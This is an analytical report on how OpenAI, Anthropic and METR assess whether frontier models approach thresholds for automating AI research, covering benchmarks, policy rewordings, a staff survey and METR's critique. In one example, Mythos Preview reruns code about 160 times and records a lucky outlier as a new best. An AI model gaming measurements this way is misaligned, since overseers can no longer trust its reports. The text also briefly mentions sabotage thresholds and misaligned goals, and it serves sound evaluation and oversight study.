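The best evidence against full replacement comes from OpenAI's own tests, which the company revised for this launch. It dropped one older test because models were close to the maximum score. It dropped another, a set of problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project, after a review found that some could not be solved under test conditions. These had made earlier models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, look further below the threshold than they were.

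In one of the new tests, agents look for the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. Each bug took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Sol did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of them. In PostTrainBench Lite, it often relied on a narrow set of strategies and did not reliably carry out a full training plan. A model with these weaknesses could not replace a company's entire research staff.

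Sol did better on narrower work. It was strong at writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware. It also scored substantially higher than GPT-5.5 on NanoGPT, a test in which agents speed up the training of a small language model. The score is the share of training time an agent removes. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI cautions that success here does not demonstrate an ability to design and run frontier model training.

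These uneven results matter for Google DeepMind's automation level because "any team" could mean every team that improves AI capabilities or at least one. A model that could do all the work of a team that only wrote low-level code would cross the threshold on the second reading but be far below it on the first. Sol's score doesn't show that it could replace even that team, but whether a somewhat better model crossed the threshold would depend on the reading.

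OpenAI's verdict on High is harder to check. The threshold depends on how much a model helps researchers, and a model can help a lot while failing many tasks. A mid-career engineer would also fail to find some bugs that took OpenAI's researchers days. OpenAI gives no score for such an engineer on the same 41 bugs, and in its discussion of the five tests it names no score that would count as High. The results are consistent with its verdict, but also with a model slightly above the threshold.

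OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updated versions of the models, warns that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas showing that it is below a threshold requires an upper bound. To conclude that a model is below the threshold, OpenAI must therefore also believe that the model can do little more than the tests show, and this belief matters more the closer the model is to the threshold.

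The levels based on a rate of progress need different evidence, because one model's test scores can't show how fast AI is improving or why. METR's time horizons at least provide a rate, but the answer depends heavily on the baseline. Progress doubles in speed when the doubling time halves, so if the baseline is METR's trend since 2019, with a doubling time of 196 days, horizons would have to double every 98 days. METR's trend since 2024, at 89 days, is already faster than that.

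Version 3.4 would probably lead to the opposite conclusion. It requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If the 89-day trend counts as such a pace, time horizons would have to double about every 45 days. METR's middle estimate for Sol implies doubling every 55 days, which is fast enough under the older baseline but not the newer one, so the result depends on which years a developer chooses for comparison. These figures can't settle whether Sol meets either policy's threshold, because they rely on a single unreliable estimate and Anthropic tracks progress with a capability index instead of time horizons.

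METR didn't mention its tenfold test in its statement on Sol. METR's conclusion about full automation probably implies a negative verdict on that test, given its November argument about the time it takes to check an AI's work. That argument is much weaker for smaller speed-ups. If checking takes 20% as long as doing the work by hand, researchers could still become up to five times faster.

METR (2026) made a related objection in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought Anthropic's overall argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Evidence that a model can't replace researchers is good evidence against a tenfold speed-up, but a company using it to rule out a doubling would also need to address partial automation.

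### Can hours be converted into a threshold?

These policies and evaluations include two partial conversions from hours of human work to a threshold, one from Anthropic and one from METR. Both can indicate that a model is below a threshold, but not that it has reached one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a checkpoint below its two research thresholds: the ability to do alone a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that had not reached this checkpoint could not have reached either threshold. METR's 20-hour ceiling worked the same way. A shorter time horizon was reassuring, but METR never claimed that a longer one would mean a tenfold speed-up.

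Anthropic's checkpoint doesn't include a success rate, which makes it hard to compare with a time horizon. A model with Sol's lowest time-horizon estimate, 11.3 hours, would pass about 81% of two-hour tasks and 57% of eight-hour ones, assuming the slope worked out earlier for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pass about 56% and 29%. An evaluator could reasonably have decided that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not reached the checkpoint, but Sol would fail to reach it only if "the ability to perform" meant passing nearly every time. The checkpoint could therefore still serve as a shortcut for clearing a leading model in November 2025, but it was of little use for that by the following summer.

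A conversion would need several more steps to also show that a model had crossed a threshold. METR's task times come from people new to a project. If the ratios of 5 to 18 that Kwa and colleagues found between newcomers and maintainers applied to AI research, Sol's 11.3 hours would correspond to between about 40 minutes and 2 hours 15 minutes of work by someone who knew the project. The conversion would then have to account for how much of a laboratory's work comes in pieces of that size, how long people spend checking the results, and how much faster research goes as a result. Each step could change the answer by a factor of two or more, so a threshold in hours would give a false sense of precision.

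### The latest verdicts

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and of Luna, a smaller model, for ChatGPT. It again classified both as below High in self-improvement.

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, covering models up to July 15. According to thezvi, the most capable was an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and does not plan to release. Anthropic concluded that its models could not replace its whole research staff, and that AI was speeding up progress but had not quite doubled its pace. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests are saturated.

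Anthropic's newer test, CoBench, measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview solves reliably. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

This is the closest any of these verdicts comes to a numerical limit, and it makes Anthropic's conclusion easier to check than OpenAI's. It still depends on judgment, because finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's work. A model could score 85% and be unable to choose a research direction, or score 70% and speed up research dramatically.

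Under version 3.4, faster progress counts towards the threshold only if automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of it. As thezvi reports, Anthropic's capability index put its Opus models on the existing trend and Mythos several months ahead of it. Anthropic believes that AI did not cause the jump to Mythos, which would mean the jump does not count. Outsiders can see the jump, but they have little way to check whether Anthropic is right about its cause.

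None of these verdicts covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, which the three companies announced in September.

### When the wording changed

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the best case for studying whether new wording can change a verdict, because the company had judged the same model two weeks earlier. On February 10, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

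On February 24, Anthropic replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold, which was automating an entry-level researcher's job, with a much higher one, a doubling of AI progress. Opus 4.6 and the evidence about it had not changed. Anthropic had not declared the old threshold crossed, so the change didn't reverse a verdict, but the new threshold was easier to rule out than the old one, which had been difficult.

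The burden of proof also changed. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, so growing doubt about AI R&D-4 would eventually have led to stronger safeguards by default. Under version 3.4, the research threshold is met if Anthropic determines that one of the two conditions holds, so doubt alone is no longer enough.

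The loss to safety was smaller than this suggests. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to meet a security standard and to make the case, in a written report, that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic had already promised such reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of its verdict. The new policy also has a separate threshold for models that could sabotage the company's work. But it no longer has a public marker for the point at which AI could do a junior researcher's job. By August, thezvi writes, substantial numbers of engineers were suggesting that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. Under the old wording, that would have made the verdict on AI R&D-4 urgent.

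The rewrite changed much more than the research thresholds. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, each capability level came with measures required to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic now separates what it promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. But if a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it must delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

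In April, Anthropic changed the wording again. Readers had pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the growth of capabilities. In the simple model above, with *a* at 0.5, a company whose researchers had become twice as productive would have crossed the threshold under the productivity reading but been less than halfway to it under the capabilities reading. Anthropic called the update minor on its website but acknowledged in the policy's changelog that some of the changes were substantive.

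The July version also settled the case where AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI's help, but AI tools restored it to normal. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the overall trend might continue unchanged. The decision makes sense given that Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway process. But such a company would depend heavily on AI for its research, and a large enough effect would count under METR's comparison with researchers who have no AI help.

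This version took effect on July 8, a week before the cutoff for the August risk report. The new wording does not seem to have affected the August result, though the timing invites suspicion. Anthropic also reported that month that AI had not quite doubled progress, which would leave its models below the threshold under either wording. The change did remove one way a later model might have crossed it.

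OpenAI, by contrast, kept the wording of its High threshold, replaced much of the evidence, and reached the same verdict. Stable wording makes it somewhat harder to shift the threshold, but without a published score for High, nobody outside the company can tell whether Sol is closer to it than its predecessors were.

### Flexible wording or fixed numbers

The case for flexible wording is that nobody knows in advance which test will reveal a danger. Anthropic's early policy specified a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and the next threshold. The company later admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It had also replaced some of the policy's test tasks with ones it considered better, and had to report this as a possible breach. When it introduced more general requirements in 2024, it argued that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be far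 too cautious.

If OpenAI had promised to treat any model with a horizon above 20 hours as High, Sol's classification would have depended on how METR scored cheating, which has little to do with how much Sol helps researchers. METR's standard estimate would have put Sol below the limit, and the other two estimates would have put it above. A fixed limit also gives a developer a reason to choose the most favorable way of measuring the horizon.

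The argument for numerical thresholds is that a developer writes its policy partly to restrain itself later. A company about to release a model has strong reasons to decide that the model hasn't really crossed a threshold. thezvi expects companies to modify a threshold or find some other way around it when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He wants them to honor thresholds even then. He accepts that rules sometimes have to become more lenient, since otherwise nobody would dare make them strict, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a release is pending.

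He also expects the reverse, that companies would act on an obviously dangerous model even if it were below the line. If so, flexible wording does some good. But outsiders then have to trust the company's judgment, and version 3.4 leaves a lot to it. Anthropic may count a doubling that it observes or merely expects, must find it "plausible" that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and must think that further acceleration "seems likely". Two honest people could disagree on each of these points after reading the same data.

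Numerical thresholds work better as triggers for closer examination than as definitions of danger. OpenAI already uses them this way in biology. In August, the updated Sol exceeded the company's indicative thresholds on three of four tests for High, and OpenAI treated the model as High without claiming that any single score proved the danger. It could do the same for self-improvement by publishing a threshold for its debugging test before it tests its next model. Anthropic's 85% threshold on CoBench could also serve as a trigger, provided that the company doesn't raise it once a model's score gets close.

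Flexible definitions would also be easier to trust if developers who reworded a threshold published their verdict on the current model under both the old wording and the new. For Opus 4.6, this would have taken Anthropic very little work, since it had finished the assessment under the old wording only two weeks earlier.

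## Anthropic's staff survey and METR's reading of it

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. METR later examined the questionnaire and the results. It agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it thought the survey provided little evidence for that. Both organizations published their reasoning.

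### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Earlier models failed tests of tasks that a junior researcher must be able to do, so Anthropic could conclude that they couldn't replace one and hadn't reached the threshold. High scores don't prove that a model can replace a junior researcher, because the job also includes long projects with unclear goals, which are hard to score automatically.

Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, while a fourfold speedup was enough to pass. In another task, it sped up low-level code 190-fold with the usual scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work. On scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, the model scored 0.612. A score below 0.6 would have shown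 that the model had not reached the threshold, but Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604.

The model still passed only 66% of the harder checks when writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, short of the required 90%. Even so, Anthropic decided that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for a rule-out. It thought measuring the model's effect on its employees' real work could be more efficient, and ultimately more accurate, than writing another fixed set of tasks. It called the survey an "initial, qualitative measure".

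### What the survey asked and how people answered

Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4) within three months if people improved its scaffolding and tools. Respondents were to answer yes if they thought this was more than 50% likely. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models. This one included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

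Eleven of the 16 thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting that it made them only slightly more productive. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

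The system card therefore gives the final count as 0 of 16 but also reports the initial answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later in February, states that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Its survey entry omits the five initial answers, though the text before it refers readers to the system card for the evaluations in general. The report rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

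Staff also estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 gave a figure and only one said 700%, the mean of the other 15 was about 115%. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for L4 work, and it had sometimes finished a week-long L4 task in under a day with some help. But staff found that it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans.

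The system card reports that no respondents thought Opus 4.6 could qualify soon, but this result depends partly on how much new tooling the question allowed. A few lines later, the system card acknowledges that some respondents felt the model would already qualify if it had powerful enough scaffolding.

### METR's objections

METR began its official review on March 6 and sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on March 25. It completed two versions of the review on April 27 and published them in May. The original covers the Risk Report as it then stood. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), assumes that Anthropic would correct two points.

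METR graded each objection as minor, significant, or critical. A minor objection was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant one created meaningful uncertainty without changing it, and a critical one would probably change it.

| Objection | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest probability that people could choose was "under 50%" | Significant |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
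| AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it | Significant |
| The report gives no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| The summary counted one missing answer as a no | Significant (original version only) |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged low estimates of the model | Minor |
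| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| The report left out that the scaffolding improvements were to be "modest" | Minor (original version only) |

METR called none of the issues critical. However, it said that without evidence from outside the report, it would have asked for much more information and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had not been reassuring enough. The grades reflect how much the issues mattered in the spring, when other evidence already pointed to a low risk, and understate how much they mattered in February, when Anthropic had to make its decision.

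The survey's answers were too coarse to distinguish a small chance from a substantial one. Someone who gave the model a 2% chance of replacing an L4 and someone who gave it a 45% chance would both have chosen "unlikely". That difference affects whether the risk counts as "very low". Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means less than 1 in 1,000. If the chance that the model has the dangerous ability is 40%, the chance that this ability leads to a catastrophe must be below 1 in 400. If the first chance is 1%, the second only has to be below 1 in 10.

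The question was also a poor fit for the burden of proof in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force at the time of the survey. Estimates under 50% from sixteen people could not show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

Anthropic followed up selectively, and people may be reluctant to repeat an alarming answer when a colleague asks them about it. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, though METR had only summaries of the conversations.

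Correcting only mistaken yes answers biases the count, even if nobody felt pressured to change their answer. By Anthropic's account, all five people it contacted had misread the question or had second thoughts. If the question was that confusing, some of the other eleven may have misread it too. This matters less if they also imagined an easier threshold, because a model that can't meet an easier standard can't meet a harder one. But anyone who imagined a harder threshold might have changed their answer from no to yes if asked again. Anthropic could have looked for such people by checking whether anyone who answered "unlikely" had also reported a very large gain in productivity.

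The survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy. It began by telling participants that their answers would be a main input to ruling ASL-4 in or out. The most important question was in a table about the capabilities of an L4 "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't consider it inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose, but thought that this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do. The effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Anthropic could easily do so by giving half the participants a neutral version.

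**Sample size.** If the 16 had been a random sample of the staff, a count of zero would be compatible with up to about 21% of all staff expecting a replacement. The first answers, five out of 16, would be compatible with 11% to 59%. A larger survey would narrow these ranges but would not correct an error that most employees share, so METR reasonably considered the sample size less important than the answer options.

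One of the five never directly answered that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR thought it would be accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. This was the only significant problem that METR (2026) found in how Anthropic had presented its evidence. One answer out of 16 makes little statistical difference, but Anthropic's statement about "none of the participants" was stronger than its data.

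Even a perfect survey on whether AI could replace junior researchers would not have settled how great the risk was. METR described a case in which AI writes all the code, runs the experiments and analyzes the results while people choose the direction of research. Research would not be fully automated, but it could still progress much faster.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, quoted in the Risk Report, cover models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. The report concluded that Opus 4.6 didn't meet this standard, but most of its argument was about full automation. Its direct evidence on acceleration was charts of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic estimated from these charts, with low confidence, that progress had been relatively steady for about a year.

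The Risk Report also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. If AI could automate another dangerous field first, showing that it can't yet automate AI research would give no warning.

### What the productivity trial adds

METR based its doubts about self-reports on its 2025 trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each task. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

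These developers were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower, even though they had just done the work themselves. Anthropic's staff had the harder task of predicting what the model could do after up to three months of improvements to its tools. METR was especially doubtful that people could judge this for a model they had not used much. Some of the staff's experience was with earlier checkpoints of Opus 4.6.

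The developers in the trial, however, overestimated how much AI helped them, so the trial doesn't show that Anthropic's survey underestimated the model. If Anthropic's employees made the same mistake, Opus 4.6 was less useful than they thought, and the rule-out was safer than it looked. The developers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed, and a correction of that size would reduce the survey's median productivity gain from 100% to about 34%.

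Relying on that correction would be risky, because the developers in the trial used older tools and judged a different question. Anthropic's staff could also have made the opposite error and underestimated the effect of better scaffolding. The experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result on the low-level coding task, which people who had used only the standard tools might not have predicted. The trial is a good reason to give the survey little weight, but it doesn't show which way the survey was wrong.

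### Agreeing about the risk but not about the evidence

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field, but wrote that "the evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this". It added that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original Risk Report.

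METR relied on two other kinds of evidence: its own test results for the model, and the fact that Opus 4.6 had been public for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a field relevant to these risks. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how its staff used the model, results from a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningfully reassuring but still thought it needed the outside evidence to call the risk very low.

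Two readers can reach the same conclusion while disagreeing about what supports it. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model can automate research. The reader expects a survey like Anthropic's to come out negative 90% of the time if the model lacks this ability and 60% of the time if it has it. A negative survey then lowers the reader's estimate only to about 7%. The reader also thinks that months of public use without a report of automation would be nearly certain if the model lacked the ability, but would happen only 5% of the time if it had it. Taking this into account lowers the estimate to about 0.4%. This reader can agree that the risk is very low and still think that the survey contributed almost nothing to that conclusion.

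The distinction matters most for later decisions. The months of public use that reassured METR came after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so they could not have informed the release. METR's review explicitly excludes Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic assessed in April. An internal model such as Model 2, the subject of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), may have no public record. Anyone who took METR's agreement as approval of the survey method might trust the same kind of survey for such a model, without the outside evidence that reassured METR about Opus 4.6.

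METR's outside evidence has weaknesses too. Its 12-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon depended heavily on a few tasks near the limit of its suite. The lack of public reports is also weaker evidence about Anthropic's laboratory, where researchers have tools and knowledge that outside users don't have. Still, a model that could do a junior researcher's whole job would be valuable to so many companies that somebody would probably have noticed.

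### Anthropic's side

Anthropic had never presented the survey as strong proof. The system card called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and put Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" where the distance to the threshold was unclear. Anthropic also examined how employees used the model for programming and found a significant number of research tasks that the model failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

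Anthropic had also limited the damage that a wrong survey result could do by taking the steps that crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required. Opus 4.6 already met the threshold's security standard, and Anthropic prepared the required written case on misalignment risks. This doesn't show that those steps were enough.

The Risk Report was more confident, and its summary described Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to fully automate research in key fields. This was partly because Anthropic's new policy concerned automating the work of whole research teams, and a model that can't replace one junior researcher can't replace a team. The survey was better evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a team than that it couldn't replace a junior researcher, which the survey was designed to test. But it was no better as evidence that AI wouldn't speed up research, which the new policy also had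 to cover.

METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the Risk Report. One would explain that a respondent had never directly answered, and the other would add that the scaffolding improvements in the question were "modest". METR removed the two related objections from its updated review because it expected these corrections, so the removal doesn't confirm that Anthropic made them. Neither correction would have affected the more serious objections, since Anthropic could not add finer answer options to a survey it had already finished.

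### What changed in later assessments

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview for the model's April system card. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it published the answers without following up.

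This dealt with the problem of selective follow-up. Anthropic had received METR's draft objections about two weeks earlier, but the card doesn't connect the two. METR's other recommendations for surveys had less visible effect. It had asked for a larger sample, and Anthropic surveyed two more people. It had asked Anthropic to describe how much access participants had to the model and for how long, but the card omits this. METR had also suggested offering an answer such as "under 1%" or letting people enter any percentage, but the published results are still organized around a 50% chance. Anthropic didn't publish the questions, so outsiders can't check whether the wording became more neutral.

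The first answers in the two surveys were also similar. Five of 16 people (31%) thought Opus 4.6 was, or could soon be, a replacement for an entry-level researcher, and five of 18 (28%) thought so of Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend. With so few respondents, the survey could easily have missed a real rise. Respondents may also have understood the question better the second time. Either way, the survey did not show a large improvement that Anthropic could see by other means, which is a serious weakness in a method for deciding whether a model is getting close to a threshold.

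For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's main reason for the rule-out was its daily experience of using the model, and no longer the survey. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, made what the card calls a "qualitative judgment" from talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment. METR could at least examine a questionnaire and count the answers, but nobody outside the company can repeat the officer's conversations.

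To clarify the judgment, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 experiments after it had finished optimizing some code, mostly rerunning the same code in the hope of a lucky measurement, and then recorded one outlier as a new best. In another, it wrote a tutorial with several factual errors and missed some of them even after the user twice asked it to check the facts. These examples show real weaknesses, but Anthropic selected them to illustrate the model's limits. They can't show how often the model fails or whether it could speed up research despite its failures.

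In the April card, Anthropic did respond to METR's point that AI could accelerate research without fully automating it. Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview could in principle speed up research dramatically through narrow abilities, but considered this unlikely. It argued that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a narrow ability would have to be extreme to make a dramatic difference, and that its staff would readily notice such an ability. The argument is reasonable, but its last step again depends on employees correctly judging how much AI helps them.

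METR had also recommended evidence that could show acceleration early, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. Anthropic began publishing the trend in a capability index, which combines many benchmark scores. This makes the verdict depend less on opinions, but the index can show acceleration only after research has produced better models.

By August, Anthropic had a more direct test, CoBench, but it still drew on staff opinion, including the engineers' suggestions that AI might soon replace junior employees. thezvi thought the reported failures were no worse than one would expect from a junior employee. According to a news item on the trading site Webull (2026), Anthropic had by then raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low". The new rating covers more capable models, so it doesn't imply that the February one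 was wrong.

The August report also looked at fields other than AI, which METR had said the February report needed to do. According to thezvi, it considered robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors and several others, and mostly found that AI was not yet having much effect. But the estimate for robotics, a speed-up of about 10%, came from an interview with one person, which is the same kind of evidence that METR had criticized, from an even smaller sample.

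## How figures on AI's share of laboratory work are read

When tests become too easy and staff opinions are unreliable, a developer can check its own records to see how much work AI already does. These records describe real research, which no test fully imitates. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. They add that it is unclear how far a higher benchmark score translates into faster work at a real company.

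In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures from their records, including AI's share of code and research work and the amount of time agents ran. None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving, though people often quote them as if they did.

### Code written by Claude

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the result conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and other software, not people, generated some of the rest. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

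The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The eightfold rise also makes the 80% figure harder to interpret. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day by hand in 2024 and now merges 800, of which Claude wrote 700. Claude's share is 87.5%, but the engineer still writes as much by hand as before. A high share can therefore mean that Claude has taken over engineers' work, added new work, or both.

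At Anthropic, AI seems to have both replaced work that people used to do and added work that nobody would otherwise have done. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Claude also made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives these fixes as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so although they may be valuable, they didn't save the company four years of work.

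Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in a post that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code. A commenter questioned this, since the post counted only code committed to relevant repositories. The objection has some merit, because someone chose to keep that code. But people may keep code that they would never have bothered to write by hand.

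In March, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

### The R&D Automation Index

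AI's share of code leaves out everything researchers do besides coding. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and engineering is done by AI.

The index uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The paper divides a frontier AI company's work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved.

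Anthropic used its own models to rate its work on this scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the evidence came from Slack messages and other internal records. In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

These percentages are easy to misread. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work. But the 90% includes the 26% that Claude leads, so work at level 3 is only about 65% of the total.

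Steady progress can produce even a rise as steep as the one from under 1% to 26% in six months. Suppose the difficulty of automating tasks follows a bell curve, with a few tasks very easy to automate, a few very hard and most in between. If steady progress raised the share at level 4 from 1% to 26% in six months, the same amount of progress would raise it to about 85% in the next six. The share would then grow more slowly as it approached 100%, even if AI kept improving at the same rate.

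Using Claude to rate Claude's work adds another uncertainty. If the rater wrongly rated one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4, the true share for August would be about 19% instead of 26%. The very low figure for February is some evidence against an error rate that high, but only if a lot of work was already at level 3 by then. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method, so another laboratory's 26% might mean something different.

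Anthropic had checked a Claude judge for bias in an earlier experiment, described in its June essay. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and asked models what they would have done next. The judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The judge evidently didn't favor Claude regardless of the facts, though its individual ratings could still be wrong. The index would be more convincing with a similar check, such as people rating a random sample of the same tasks.

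### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The announcement doesn't state what success rate a system needs to qualify, but OpenAI reports how its agents perform on tasks from its researchers. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI estimates how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Needing this help is consistent with the definition, since an intern works under direction, but it means the agents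 often couldn't finish a day's work alone, let alone several days' work.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable when calculating a success rate, but it probably excludes much of the research where it takes some time to learn whether an idea was good.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving a problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports six hours of interactive agent work for each employee hour, a higher ratio. This doesn't show that Anthropic is further ahead, because OpenAI's figure covers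 only its research organization and the companies may count agents' hours differently.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch's categories. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text the agents produced. This suggests that people still do the planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. A decision to cancel a large experiment might take one sentence, while the experiment's code takes thousands of lines.

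### A large share of the work and a small gain in speed

AI writes most of Anthropic's code and takes part in over 90% of its research work, yet the company found in August that AI had not quite doubled the pace of progress. A simple calculation shows how both can be true.

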